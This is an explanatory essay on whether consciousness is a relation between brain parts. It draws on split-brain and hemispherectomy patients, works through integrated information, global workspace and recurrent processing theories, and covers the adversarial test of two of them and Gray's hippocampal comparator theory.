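# Consciousness as a relation between brain parts: the evidence from split-brain patients and damaged hemispheres

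## What it means to call consciousness a relation between brain parts

The human brain has two hemispheres, and a thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum carries most of the signals between them. Since about 1940, surgeons have sometimes cut this band to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In other patients with epilepsy, they have removed or disconnected a whole hemisphere. After either operation, many patients still talk, recognise their families, describe what they see and feel, and say they are conscious.

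Split-brain patients' reports are a puzzle for the long-standing idea in neurology and philosophy that no single part of the brain is conscious by itself and that experience arises from interactions between the parts. Some version of this idea seems hard to avoid, since a lone neuron presumably experiences nothing. But if experience depends on these interactions, cutting the largest connection in the brain should change it drastically, and the patients report no drastic change. Perhaps the interactions that matter happen elsewhere, or perhaps the patients' reports are a poor guide to what has happened to their experience. We need definitions before we can decide between these explanations, because both "consciousness" and "relation" can mean several things.

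### Experience, wakefulness, report and self-awareness

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, whereas there is presumably nothing it is like to be a kidney. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2008) gives two examples of conscious states: the taste of a good macchiato and the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

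*Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that neurologists treat wakefulness, or arousal, as separate from awareness. A patient in a coma shows neither. A patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (the older name is "vegetative state") opens their eyes, yawns and goes through cycles of sleep and waking, but shows no awareness of anything. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows some sign of awareness, perhaps only by following a moving object with their eyes. Awareness can also occur without wakefulness, as when a sleeping person has a vivid dream.

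Experience is also different from the ability to report it. *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) uses the philosopher Ned Block's term "access consciousness" for a state whose content a person can report, reason from and use in deliberate action. Someone who sees a red book normally has both the experience and the access, and Bayne and Chalmers think the two arguably almost always occur together in practice. They are still different concepts, and damaged brains are an obvious place to look for one without the other.

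Self-awareness is knowledge about oneself, such as knowing that one is in pain or that one's left arm does not move. A person absorbed in a film may have a great deal of experience and very little self-awareness. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes the two sharply, treating self-monitoring as information that several subsystems have in common and experience as information that no subsystem carries alone. Other papers blur the distinction. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* argues that the corpus callosum has an essential role in conscious experience, citing a finding that conscious reports of sounds depend on signals from the right auditory cortex to the left. That finding concerns reports, and it leaves open whether a person still experiences the sound without those signals.

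Subject unity concerns how many points of view a brain has. Bayne and Chalmers call two experiences subject-unified when the same subject has both at the same time. They point out that this makes unity trivial if we assume a single subject, because all of a person's experiences at a given time then belong to the same subject. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from several sides of the debate, avoids this problem by defining subject unity for a brain instead of a person. A brain has subject unity if all the experiences it generates belong to one subject, with one first-person perspective, and lacks it if it contains two or more such perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised April 2025) treats the number of subjects in a split brain as unsettled. A brain with two subjects would still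 have experiences, so a lack of subject unity is not a loss of consciousness.

### Three claims, and what would refute them

"Consciousness is a relation between brain parts" can mean at least the following:

- The general relational claim: experience requires causal interaction among some parts of a brain, whichever they are.
- The interhemispheric claim: experience requires interaction between the left and right hemispheres.
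- The comparison claim: experience requires one part of a brain to represent, monitor or compare the state of another.

These are claims about what is necessary for experience, not what is sufficient for it. Only a case of experience without the relation would count against them, so finding two brain areas that interact heavily in a deeply anaesthetised person would not.

The interhemispheric claim would be refuted by one person who has experiences with only one working hemisphere, or with two hemispheres that exchange nothing at all. Perhaps for that reason, the bare claim has few defenders. Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, comes close to it. He proposes that what he calls the "conscious-mind", the capacity to appreciate one's own experience as it unfolds in time, emerges only from two differing representations of the self, one in each hemisphere. But he grants that either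 hemisphere is sufficient for some form of conscious experience, so his theory concerns a special kind of consciousness and not experience in general. He also accepts that people who have lost a hemisphere have full and unified experience, which fits poorly even with this restricted version of the claim.

The general relational claim is much harder to refute. A counterexample would be experience in a piece of brain whose parts have no effect on one another, and surgery doesn't produce such a piece. Even a hemisphere cut off from everything else contains billions of neurons wired to each other. But if the claim is left vague, it rules out almost nothing. It becomes testable once a theorist specifies which interactions experience requires and how much of them, and a failed test then counts against that theorist's version.

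To refute the comparison claim, researchers would need to find a person who has experiences even though the monitoring part of their brain is missing or not working, and they would have to know where the monitoring happens to recognise such a person. A stroke patient who fails to notice that an arm is paralysed has lost some check on the state of the body, but still sees, hears and talks. This is evidence that experience in general does not require that particular check. It does not refute the comparison claim, because some other comparison may still be happening elsewhere in the brain.

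The claims are also partly independent. The interhemispheric claim and the comparison claim each imply the general one, because hemispheres cannot interact, and one part cannot monitor another, unless some parts of the brain affect others. The general claim implies neither of them. If someone is conscious with one hemisphere, the interhemispheric claim is false, but the other two may still be true, because the remaining hemisphere has parts that interact and no one has shown that it lacks parts that monitor other parts. Similarly, proof that experience needs no monitor would refute the comparison claim but not the general one.

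Two subjects in one split brain would be closer to evidence for the general relational claim than evidence against it. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi describes a simplified model in which cutting the callosal connections replaces one large integrated system with two smaller ones, and he takes each hemisphere of a split-brain patient to have its own private experience. As de Haan and colleagues note, a theory of this kind would have difficulty explaining a split brain with a single subject.

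### The connections and the crossings

Nearly every structure in the brain comes in a left and a right copy. About 200 million fibres connect the two sides of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the hemispheres, through the corpus callosum, according to the neuroscientist Christof Koch in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*. Anatomists divide the corpus callosum, from front to back, into the rostrum, genu, body, isthmus and splenium. Fibres near the front link the frontal lobes, and fibres near the back link the visual areas. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) tests the standard map, in which the splenium carries visual information between the hemispheres and the rear of the callosal body carries touch.

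Smaller bridges also connect the hemispheres, including the anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures. Beneath the cortex lie the thalamus, a paired structure near the middle of the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Clusters of neurons in both keep the cortex aroused. Koch thinks these clusters make experience possible but don't supply its content. A person can lose large areas of cortex without losing consciousness altogether, but damage no bigger than a sugar cube to the intralaminar nuclei on both sides of the thalamus abolishes consciousness, most likely permanently.

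Deep structures also pass information between the hemispheres. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, combines visual signals from both hemispheres and projects back to both, and split-brain surgery leaves it intact. Because the two halves stay connected through such structures, a split-brain patient who has experiences is not a clear counterexample to the interhemispheric claim.

Visual information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes to the left hemisphere, whichever eye receives it. Touch from the hands also crosses to the opposite hemisphere. Control of the hands crosses less strictly: each hemisphere has some influence over the upper arm on its own side, but fine finger movements depend on the opposite hemisphere. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Kakinuma, Osawa and colleagues (2024) studied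 17 people with epilepsy in *Assessment of language lateralization in epilepsy patients using the super-selective Wada test* and found language on the left in 12, on the right in three and on both sides in two. Unusual arrangements are more common in people with epilepsy than in the general population, but split-brain patients have epilepsy too, so nobody can assume where speech is located in any one of them.

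### What the surgeons cut, remove or silence

Callosotomy cuts all or part of the corpus callosum. Commissurotomy, the older operation, also cuts smaller connections between the hemispheres, such as the anterior and hippocampal commissures. Bayne considers the differences between the two groups of patients slight and calls both groups "split-brain".

Hemispherectomy removes a hemisphere or most of it. The classical operation took out the whole hemisphere except the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement, and some patients deteriorated years later from slow bleeding and a build-up of fluid in the skull. In response, the Montreal surgeon Theodore Rasmussen devised "functional" hemispherectomy, which removes part of the hemisphere and disconnects the rest. *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy* (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024) describes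 how surgeons moved from this operation to hemispherotomy, which disconnects the hemisphere but removes little or no tissue. The disconnected hemisphere stays in the skull, alive and with its blood supply.

The Wada test is meant to shut down one hemisphere for a few minutes. A doctor injects an anaesthetic, traditionally amobarbital and now often propofol, into the artery that feeds one side of the brain. The opposite side of the body goes limp, and if the drug has reached the hemisphere responsible for speech, the patient cannot speak. Kakinuma and colleagues point out that the drug can leak into the other hemisphere through connecting arteries, or spread unevenly and miss some regions. They say side effects spoil 10 to 30 per cent of classical Wada tests.

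These procedures take away different things. A complete callosotomy leaves both hemispheres working but removes most of the direct communication between their cortices. Hemispherectomy removes one hemisphere and therefore all its interactions with the rest of the brain. Hemispherotomy leaves living tissue with its internal connections intact, but that tissue can't receive sensory signals or control muscles, so we can't find out whether anything is experienced there by asking.

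### Testing one hemisphere at a time

Because vision and touch cross over, an experimenter can deliver a stimulus to one hemisphere. Usually, the patient looks at a central point while the experimenter flashes a word or picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. At the bedside, Bekir and colleagues used a simpler version in which the patient stared at the experimenter's nose while the experimenter held up fingers to the left or right. For touch, a blindfolded patient handled a spoon or a pair of scissors with one hand, over a towel so that the patient couldn't identify the object by its sound. These tests depend on the patient's cooperation. The team could not complete the finger test with one of the four patients, who had trouble holding their gaze steady or perhaps lost interest.

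In an intact brain, the information stays confined to one hemisphere only for a moment, because the corpus callosum soon carries it to the other. In a split brain, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) says, it "more or less stays put". The experimenter then chooses the response. If a patient's speech is controlled by the left hemisphere, naming an object in the right hand is an uncrossed trial, in which stimulus and response involve the same hemisphere, and naming an object in the left hand is a crossed trial. Bekir and colleagues diagnose a disconnection syndrome when a patient performs better than chance on the uncrossed trials of a task but no better than chance on the crossed ones. Without the uncrossed success, the patient might simply have misunderstood the instructions. Success on crossed trials is hard to interpret because of cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere starts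 a small movement of the eyes or face that can give the other a clue to the answer.

Bayne describes a typical experiment in which the word "key-ring" is shown with "key" to the left of the patient's gaze and "ring" to the right. Asked what she sees, the patient says "ring", but her left hand picks out a picture of a key. Her spoken answer does not rule out an experience of "key", because it came from the left hemisphere, which never received that half of the word. Bayne also points out that if consciousness required speech, infants and people who have lost their language to brain damage would not be conscious.

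When earlier split-brain patients said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they could not tell what it was. In later experiments, which de Haan and colleagues review, patients could say aloud that something had appeared on the left, and where, although they often could not name it.

Report and experience can also diverge in patients whose brains are not split. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 241 brain-injured patients who showed no visible response to commands. Researchers recorded their brain activity while asking them to perform a mental task, such as imagining a game of tennis. In sixty of them, a quarter, the recordings showed that they were following the instruction. The recordings also missed people who could follow commands. Of 112 patients who did respond visibly, only 43 showed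 a response in the brain data. The lack of a response on one measure, whether speech or a brain recording, is therefore weak evidence that experience is absent.

It is also a mistake to treat every correct response as proof of experience. Healthy brains do a great deal unconsciously, and unconscious processing might guide the left hand that picks the key. Bayne argues that the right hemisphere does too much for this to be plausible. In one experiment on split-brain patients, it identified test items and produced fitting emotional reactions to them about as well as the left hemisphere did, which is far beyond anything researchers have shown unconscious processing to do. That is a good reason to think the right hemisphere has experiences, but the argument depends on how much unconscious processing can do, and someone who sets that limit higher can reject it.

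## Theories in which brain parts must exchange information

Integrated information theory, global neuronal workspace theory and recurrent processing theory are three influential theories that distinguish conscious from unconscious processing by how brain parts affect one another. Each is a more precise version of the general claim that consciousness is a relation between brain parts, because it specifies the interaction that experience requires. The theories specify different interactions, so they also differ about what happens when a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum.

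### Integrated information and the weakest link

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Giulio Tononi motivates his theory with a digital camera whose sensor is made of a million light detectors. If each detector can be on or off, the sensor has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states and so holds an enormous amount of information, yet nobody thinks the camera sees anything. Tononi argues that this is because no detector affects any other. The camera would perform just as well if the chip were cut into a million separate detectors. In a brain, the state of each part depends on the states of many others. Tononi concludes that experience requires both many possible states and causal interactions that unite the parts into a single system. His quantity Φ (phi) is meant to measure both at once.

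To calculate Φ, we divide a system into two parts, A and B. We then replace A's outputs with random noise, so that A sends every possible signal equally often, and work out how much of the variation in B comes from A. The noise stops B from influencing A, so any dependence between the two must be A's causal effect on B. Tononi calls the size of this effect the effective information from A to B. It equals H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). We then do the same from B to A and add the two results.

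The simplest example is a pair of units that can each be on or off, where each unit copies the other's last state. If a coin toss sets A, B then copies that value. A and B each have 1 bit of entropy, but their joint entropy is also only 1 bit, because A's state determines B's. The effective information from A to B is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit from B to A, for a total of 2 bits. There is only one way to divide two units, so Φ is 2 bits. If we cut both links, the joint entropy rises to 2 bits, the effective information in each direction is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and Φ is 0.

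There are many ways to divide a larger system, and Φ is the effective information across its weakest division. Suppose four units form two copying pairs, A with B and C with D, with no links between the pairs. A division that puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other cuts through both pairs, and 4 bits cross it. Judged by that division alone, the four units look well integrated. But nothing crosses the division between the two pairs, so the whole has a Φ of 0, while each pair keeps its 2 bits. (To find the weakest division fairly, Tononi first divides each total by the most information the smaller side could hold. Otherwise the search would favour splitting off a single unit, which can never send or receive much. Φ is the total before this adjustment.)

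In the 2004 theory, a "complex" is a set of units that has a Φ above zero and isn't part of a larger set with a higher Φ. Tononi identifies complexes with subjects of experience. The four units above form two complexes, one for each pair, and no complex includes all four. He expects the complex with the highest Φ in a human brain to lie in the cortex and thalamus. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but its patches work largely independently, so he expects it to have many small complexes with low Φ. This fits the fact that damage to the cerebellum has little effect on consciousness.

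In Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on the capacity of the brain's parts to affect each other, not on their activity. He imagines a brain in which someone blocks the connections between neurons but stimulates every neuron to fire exactly as it does in a normal conscious brain. He predicts that this brain would be unconscious. This is an unusually pure statement of the general relational claim, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it, because if the stimulation extended to the nerves that control speech, the person would go on saying that they were conscious.

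### Tononi's simulated split brain

Tononi also simulated a split brain. His model had two sets of eight elements, one for each hemisphere, with links in both directions representing the corpus callosum. One further element, representing structures beneath the cortex, sent signals to all the others. *An information integration theory of consciousness* reports that the sixteen "cortical" elements formed one complex with a Φ of 72 bits. After Tononi cut the callosal links, they formed two complexes of eight elements, each with a Φ of 61 bits.

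Each half therefore kept about 85 per cent of the original value. If Φ measures the amount of experience, this might help explain why split-brain patients notice so little change. But Tononi chose the wiring, and sixteen elements are a very rough model of a cortex. The simulation shows what the theory implies about such a system, but it is not independent evidence that a split brain contains two subjects.

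The model also contained a weaker complex, made up of the subcortical element and the two hemispheres. Together they had a Φ of 10 bits before the cut, and they still formed a complex of low Φ afterwards. Under the 2004 definition, this complex is also a subject of experience, a faint one that spans both hemispheres and exists alongside the two strong ones. Tononi says only that in a sense the hemispheres still form an integrated entity. Later versions of the theory rule out this third subject.

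### The current version and the exclusion postulate

Tononi and his collaborators have revised the theory several times. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from properties they think every experience must have, such as being unified and having definite borders, and infer what a physical system needs in order to have them. They use system integrated information, written φs (small phi), to identify which sets of units are complexes, and capital Φ for the amount of experience a complex has. Φ previously served both purposes. *System Integrated Information* (2022) is devoted to φs.

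The new measure applies to a system's current state rather than to everything its parts could do to each other. Let p be the probability that the current state leads to the next state it most strongly specifies, and let q be the probability of that same next state after noise replaces the signals across a division of the system. The integrated information on the effect side is then p × log₂(p/q). If the noise lowers the probability from 1 to ½, the result is 1. If it lowers the probability from ½ to ¼, the result is only ½, because the current state determined the next one less strongly even without the noise. A similar calculation covers the system's past, and φs is the smaller of the two results at the weakest division.

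This makes two-way interaction a strict requirement. In Tononi's 2004 paper, a chain of four elements, each affecting only the next, has a Φ of 10 bits. The same chain now has a φs of zero, because none of the other elements affects the first.

Albantakis and colleagues calculate the capital Φ by adding up the contributions of all the causes and effects that subsets of the complex specify within it, and of the overlaps among them. φs and Φ do not always rise and fall together. A ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65, while a six-unit network with many cross-connections has a Φ of 6,747.

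For split brains, the most important change is the exclusion postulate. The 2004 rule disqualified a set of units only if a larger set with higher Φ contained it. Exclusion disqualifies any set that overlaps with one that has a higher φs, whether the stronger set is larger or smaller. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units together have a φs of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.06. Under this rule, only the pair is conscious, although the third unit interacts with it. Albantakis and colleagues base the postulate on the claim that experience is definite. A person who wakes up in a bedroom sees the scene in front of them, without a second experience of only its left side or a third that includes the wall behind their head.

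Exclusion eliminates the faint third subject in Tononi's split brain, because each hemisphere has a higher value than the combination. It also means that two hemispheres could be separate subjects while still partly connected. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units in three strongly linked pairs, with weak links between the pairs. Despite the weak links, the network splits into three complexes. By the same reasoning, any signals that still pass between the hemispheres through the thalamus and brainstem after a callosotomy may not be enough to make them one subject.

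### Can experience depend on something outside the system?

Under exclusion, consciousness belongs only to the system with the most integrated information among those that overlap. Whether a system is conscious therefore depends on how it compares with other systems, just as whether someone is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that consciousness seems to be an intrinsic property, one that an exact physical duplicate of a conscious system would also have.

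If a system S is part of a larger system T, and T has the highest value of all the systems that overlap with it, then by exclusion T is conscious and S is not. An exact duplicate of S could be connected to simple devices that send it the same signals that S receives from the rest of T. No larger system with a higher value would contain the duplicate, so it would be conscious, provided that none of its own parts had a higher value either. S and its duplicate would have the same parts in the same states and receive the same signals, but only the duplicate would be conscious. Blackmon concludes that on this theory consciousness isn't intrinsic.

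He adds that neuroscientists could in principle make a person unconscious by building the conscious part of their brain into a more integrated system, while keeping that part working exactly as it would have otherwise. The person's consciousness would change because of conditions outside that part, possibly far away, without any difference in the signals reaching it. Anyone who knew the theory was true could also infer, just from being conscious, that they were not contained in a more integrated system anywhere in the universe.

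Tononi has defended exclusion by appealing to Occam's razor, because it avoids positing extra conscious systems that would make no further difference. Blackmon replies that exclusion reduces only the number of conscious systems. The theory has to accept that one system can be conscious while another, physically identical to it, is not. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) offer a better defence in *Integrated information theory*. They argue that experience is intrinsic only in the sense that it doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, so matter outside a system may still affect whether the system is conscious.

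This removes the contradiction between exclusion and the theory's claim that experience is intrinsic, but a defender still has to accept that two identical pieces of tissue with identical inputs could differ in whether they are conscious. A more careful definition of "intrinsic" will not persuade people who find this absurd. Blackmon would give up exclusion and let conscious systems overlap, even if that means a brain contains many of them.

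Callosotomy comes close to providing the comparison that Blackmon's argument requires. According to the theory, the right hemisphere of an intact brain has no experience of its own because it belongs to a more integrated whole, and it gains its own experience when a surgeon cuts the link between the hemispheres. But the operation also changes the signals that the hemisphere receives, so the comparison isn't clean.

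### Why nobody has measured Φ in a brain

All these statements about which part of a brain has the most integrated information rest on qualitative reasoning. As Barrett and colleagues explain, the formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. At the scales researchers normally model, brain activity also depends on what happened earlier, so the formulas give no definite answer for a brain. The result would also depend on how finely we divide the brain into units and time into steps. The theory requires a search through all possible divisions, and nobody has worked out how to do it.

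Researchers use substitutes for Φ, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. An experimenter delivers a magnetic pulse to the brain through the scalp and records the electrical response. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response is uniform and stays near the site of the pulse, whereas in conscious people it is more varied and spreads across the cortex. This is good evidence that widespread, varied interaction accompanies consciousness, but much weaker evidence for Φ in particular. Barrett and colleagues point out that the results are equally compatible with a more modest version of the theory, and arguably with global neuronal workspace theory.

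### Competition, ignition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the original global workspace theory. As *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes it, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and only the most significant information enters a shared workspace. The workspace holds a small amount of information for a few seconds at most, and that information is conscious.

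Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists have turned this into a theory about brain circuits, called global neuronal workspace theory. They place the workspace in a long-distance network that links the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with parietal areas and the higher sensory areas. Signals from the senses compete, and when one wins, activity in the network rises sharply, which is called ignition, and the network broadcasts the winning content to the rest of the brain. The person can then describe it, remember it and use it to decide what to do. A word that flashes by too quickly may activate visual areas and even influence what the person does next, but according to the theory, it remains unconscious if it doesn't ignite the network.

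In global workspace theory, experience requires broadcasting information to many parts of the brain at once, and a high degree of integration within one region is not enough. The theory leaves little or no room for experience without access, in Block's sense. This makes it easier to test than Tononi's theory, since people can usually report what the workspace broadcasts, but unattractive to anyone who thinks that people experience more than they can report or use.

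### Feedback loops within the visual cortex

Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, requires much less. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual cortex, from areas that respond to simple features such as edges to areas that respond to whole objects. The later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones. On Lamme's view, the forward sweep is unconscious, and visual experience arises once signals travel both ways in local loops. The loops don't need to include the prefrontal cortex, so someone could experience a picture without being able to report it. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* mentions that Block classifies Lamme's theory as biological, meaning that it identifies consciousness with a particular process in living brains.

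Tononi cites an experiment on monkeys that fits the idea. After a picture appeared, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex increased their firing whether or not the animal reported seeing a figure. Their firing began to predict whether the animal had detected the figure only after 80 to 100 milliseconds. The delay leaves time for signals to return from later areas. But the animal's report was the only sign of its experience, so the late activity may be related to attention or to preparing the report rather than to experience itself.

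### What the theories predict for split and missing hemispheres

Integrated information theory predicts that gradually cutting the corpus callosum would abruptly turn one mind into two. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Christof Koch writes that the patient would keep one mind until the loss of a few more nerve fibres made the integrated information of the two hemispheres together fall below that of one of them alone. He applies the same reasoning to a patient known as BT, who kept about a centimetre of the splenium and, in Koch's view, a single mind. Nobody can calculate these values, so surgeons can't use the theory to predict where the threshold lies.

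According to *Conscious unity, split perception*, workspace theory similarly predicts that, without a cortical connection, each part of the brain should become a conscious agent of its own. Each hemisphere has its own prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas, so each could ignite and broadcast separately. If a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right, "key" could win the competition in the right hemisphere while "ring" wins in the left. This prediction is less secure than Koch's, because workspace theory has no rule like exclusion for counting subjects, and a defender could say that the remaining connections beneath the cortex carry enough of the broadcast to maintain a single workspace. Patients who respond to both visual fields with either hand would then be less of a problem for the theory than the paper suggests, though the defender would need to show that these connections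 can carry so much.

Recurrent processing theory implies that visual experience continues in both hemispheres, because the operation cuts the loops between them but leaves those within each one intact. The right hemisphere would experience "key" whether or not the patient could say so. The theory doesn't settle whether one subject or two would have these experiences, because it explains how an experience arises, not what makes two experiences belong to the same subject.

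All three theories allow that a person could still be conscious after losing a hemisphere, because the remaining one still has integrated circuits, a network that can broadcast, and feedback loops in its visual cortex. Another of Tononi's simulations suggests that the change might be small. When he inactivated the four "auditory" elements of a twelve-element complex, the complex shrank to eight elements, but its Φ fell only from 61 to 57 bits. Albantakis and colleagues predict that if part of a complex stops working completely, the person will lose the experiences that depended on it and be unaware that anything is missing.

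None of these theories implies the interhemispheric claim. They would be harder to defend if someone without the cortical circuits they rely on still had experiences.

### A direct test of two of the theories

Researchers have also tested the theories against each other in people with intact brains. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan that supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory had agreed on with neutral researchers. Both camps committed in advance to predictions and to what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported the results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had their brains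 scanned, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded from outside the head, and 34 had epilepsy and already had electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. They had to watch for targets, such as a particular face. The most informative trials were those with pictures irrelevant to the task, because brain activity on these trials was less likely to reflect decisions or reports. The pictures were easy to see, so a theory's supporters couldn't blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

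One set of predictions concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. Supporters of integrated information theory expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex, while workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a necessary role. A computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes at the back. Its accuracy was about 70 per cent using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results fit both theories. But the program could read the direction of a face only from the electrodes at the back. The participants presumably saw which way each face was turned, so supporters of workspace theory have to explain why the prefrontal cortex seemed to lack this information.

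A second set of predictions concerned timing. Workspace theorists had predicted an ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and another when it disappears, since the experience changes both times. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. An exploratory search later found one electrode with something like the pattern, though earlier than predicted. The method was sensitive enough to find the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, which makes the prefrontal result the most damaging one for workspace theory. Integrated information theory passed its timing test because some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did. However, only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed such activity, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second even when the face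 stayed on the screen.

The last set of predictions is the most relevant to consciousness as a relation, because it concerned communication between brain areas. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas which respond to faces or objects would stay synchronised with the early visual areas at high frequencies for as long as the person saw the picture. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony at low frequencies. Workspace theorists had predicted a short burst of synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. The researchers did not find this in the electrode recordings using the agreed measure, but they did find it using a different measure they tried afterwards.

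The lack of sustained synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory than it looks, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Synchrony is also a correlation, whereas Φ depends on how the parts of a system would affect each other if someone intervened on them, and two areas can affect each other without their activity being synchronized. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the study tested proposals about where and when the theories' mechanisms operate in the brain, and that theorists could revise these proposals and keep the mathematical or computational core. That defence is fair after one failed test, but if theorists needed it after every failed test, the theory would no longer predict anything about brains.

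The dispute continued in 2026. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the results, and argues that the failures reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Ferrante and colleagues had no recordings from single neurons, which are rarely possible in people, and hoped that animal studies would help supply this evidence. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped Dehaene develop the workspace theory.

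## Theories in which one brain part monitors or compares another

In some theories, experience arises only when one process in the brain checks or represents another, which makes them versions of the comparison claim. They are appealing partly because being conscious of a pain seems to involve noticing it, and it is natural to think of the noticing as something additional to the pain. In workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, by contrast, one area excites another, signals come back, and activity spreads, but these interactions don't have to be about anything.

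### Gray's comparator

A comparator checks an actual state against an expected one and signals whether they match. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Numan, 2015) reviews decades of work on comparators in the brain, including one that the psychologist Jeffrey Gray described in 1982. Gray placed it in the subiculum, a part of the hippocampal region, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is central to memory.

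Suppose a woman walks into her dark kitchen and reaches for the light switch. Sensory areas of the cortex send the subiculum information about the present scene, and the prefrontal cortex sends it information about the movement she intends. The thalamus and several areas of cortex send it a prediction that the room will light up. When she presses the switch, the sensory areas send the subiculum the actual result. If the result matches the prediction, she carries on. If the room stays dark, the comparator sends an error signal to the areas that plan actions, which interrupt the plan.

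So far this is only a theory of behaviour. In *The Contents of Consciousness* (1995), Gray proposed that the comparator's outputs are also the contents of consciousness. What we experience from moment to moment corresponds to the result of comparing the perceived world with a predicted one. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains in *Overworking the Hippocampus* (1995), Gray thought that elaborate descriptions from all the senses circulate through the subiculum, and that feedback from the comparator helps shape the description that becomes conscious. These descriptions are much richer than a bare signal of "match" or "mismatch", which would contain too little information to account for how a kitchen looks to us.

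There is good evidence that the hippocampus makes comparisons of roughly this kind. Numan describes O. S. Vinogradova's recordings from hippocampal neurons in rabbits. The neurons stopped responding to a tone after many repetitions, and started again when she changed its pitch or length slightly. In a 2006 experiment by Kumaran and Maguire, people saw four pictures in a fixed order. They then saw the same pictures in the same order, in an entirely new order, or with only the last two swapped. The left hippocampus responded most strongly to the swap, where the first two pictures led people to expect a different ending. It responded no more strongly to the entirely new order than to the old one.

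The participants presumably saw the pictures just as vividly in every order. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the hippocampus detects broken expectations, but provides little evidence about whether its output is what people experience. Gray may also have chosen the wrong part of the hippocampal region. When rats explore an unfamiliar place, cells change the timing of their firing in the neighbouring area CA1 but not in the subiculum.

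### The critics and Gray's reply

*Consciousness beyond the comparator* (1995), a commentary published with Gray's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, objects that a system can determine whether two things match without producing any experience. If so, being the output of a comparator is not enough to make something conscious, and Gray needs a further condition to specify which outputs are conscious.

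Others complained that Gray had described a correlation without explaining it. Even if every experience coincided with an output of the comparator, we would not know why the two go together. *Correlating mind and body* (1995) adds that Gray brings consciousness into the model simply by assuming that it is identical to something in the brain. *Septohippocampal comparator* (1995) suggests that the comparator has a more modest role, as part of a feedback loop that strengthens the brain's representation of anything new, making the person more likely to experience or remember it. That would explain how the comparator influences what we are conscious of without making it the source of experience. *Reticular-thalamic activation of the cortex generates conscious contents* (1995) also accepts that the comparator contributes importantly to awareness, but denies that it explains how the brain generates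 conscious contents.

The most important objection to the comparison claim concerns brain damage. If experience depends on the subiculum, destroying the subiculum should abolish experience. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet pointed this out to Gray, and Dennett reports that Gray called the prediction "apparently false". An experiment that Numan cites for another purpose supports this objection. Healthy people remembered objects better when they controlled what they looked at than when they watched passively. People with hippocampal damage did not, but they could evidently still see the objects and follow the instructions. The result isn't decisive, because the damage may have spared part of the comparator, but it is not what we would expect if conscious vision depended on an intact hippocampus.

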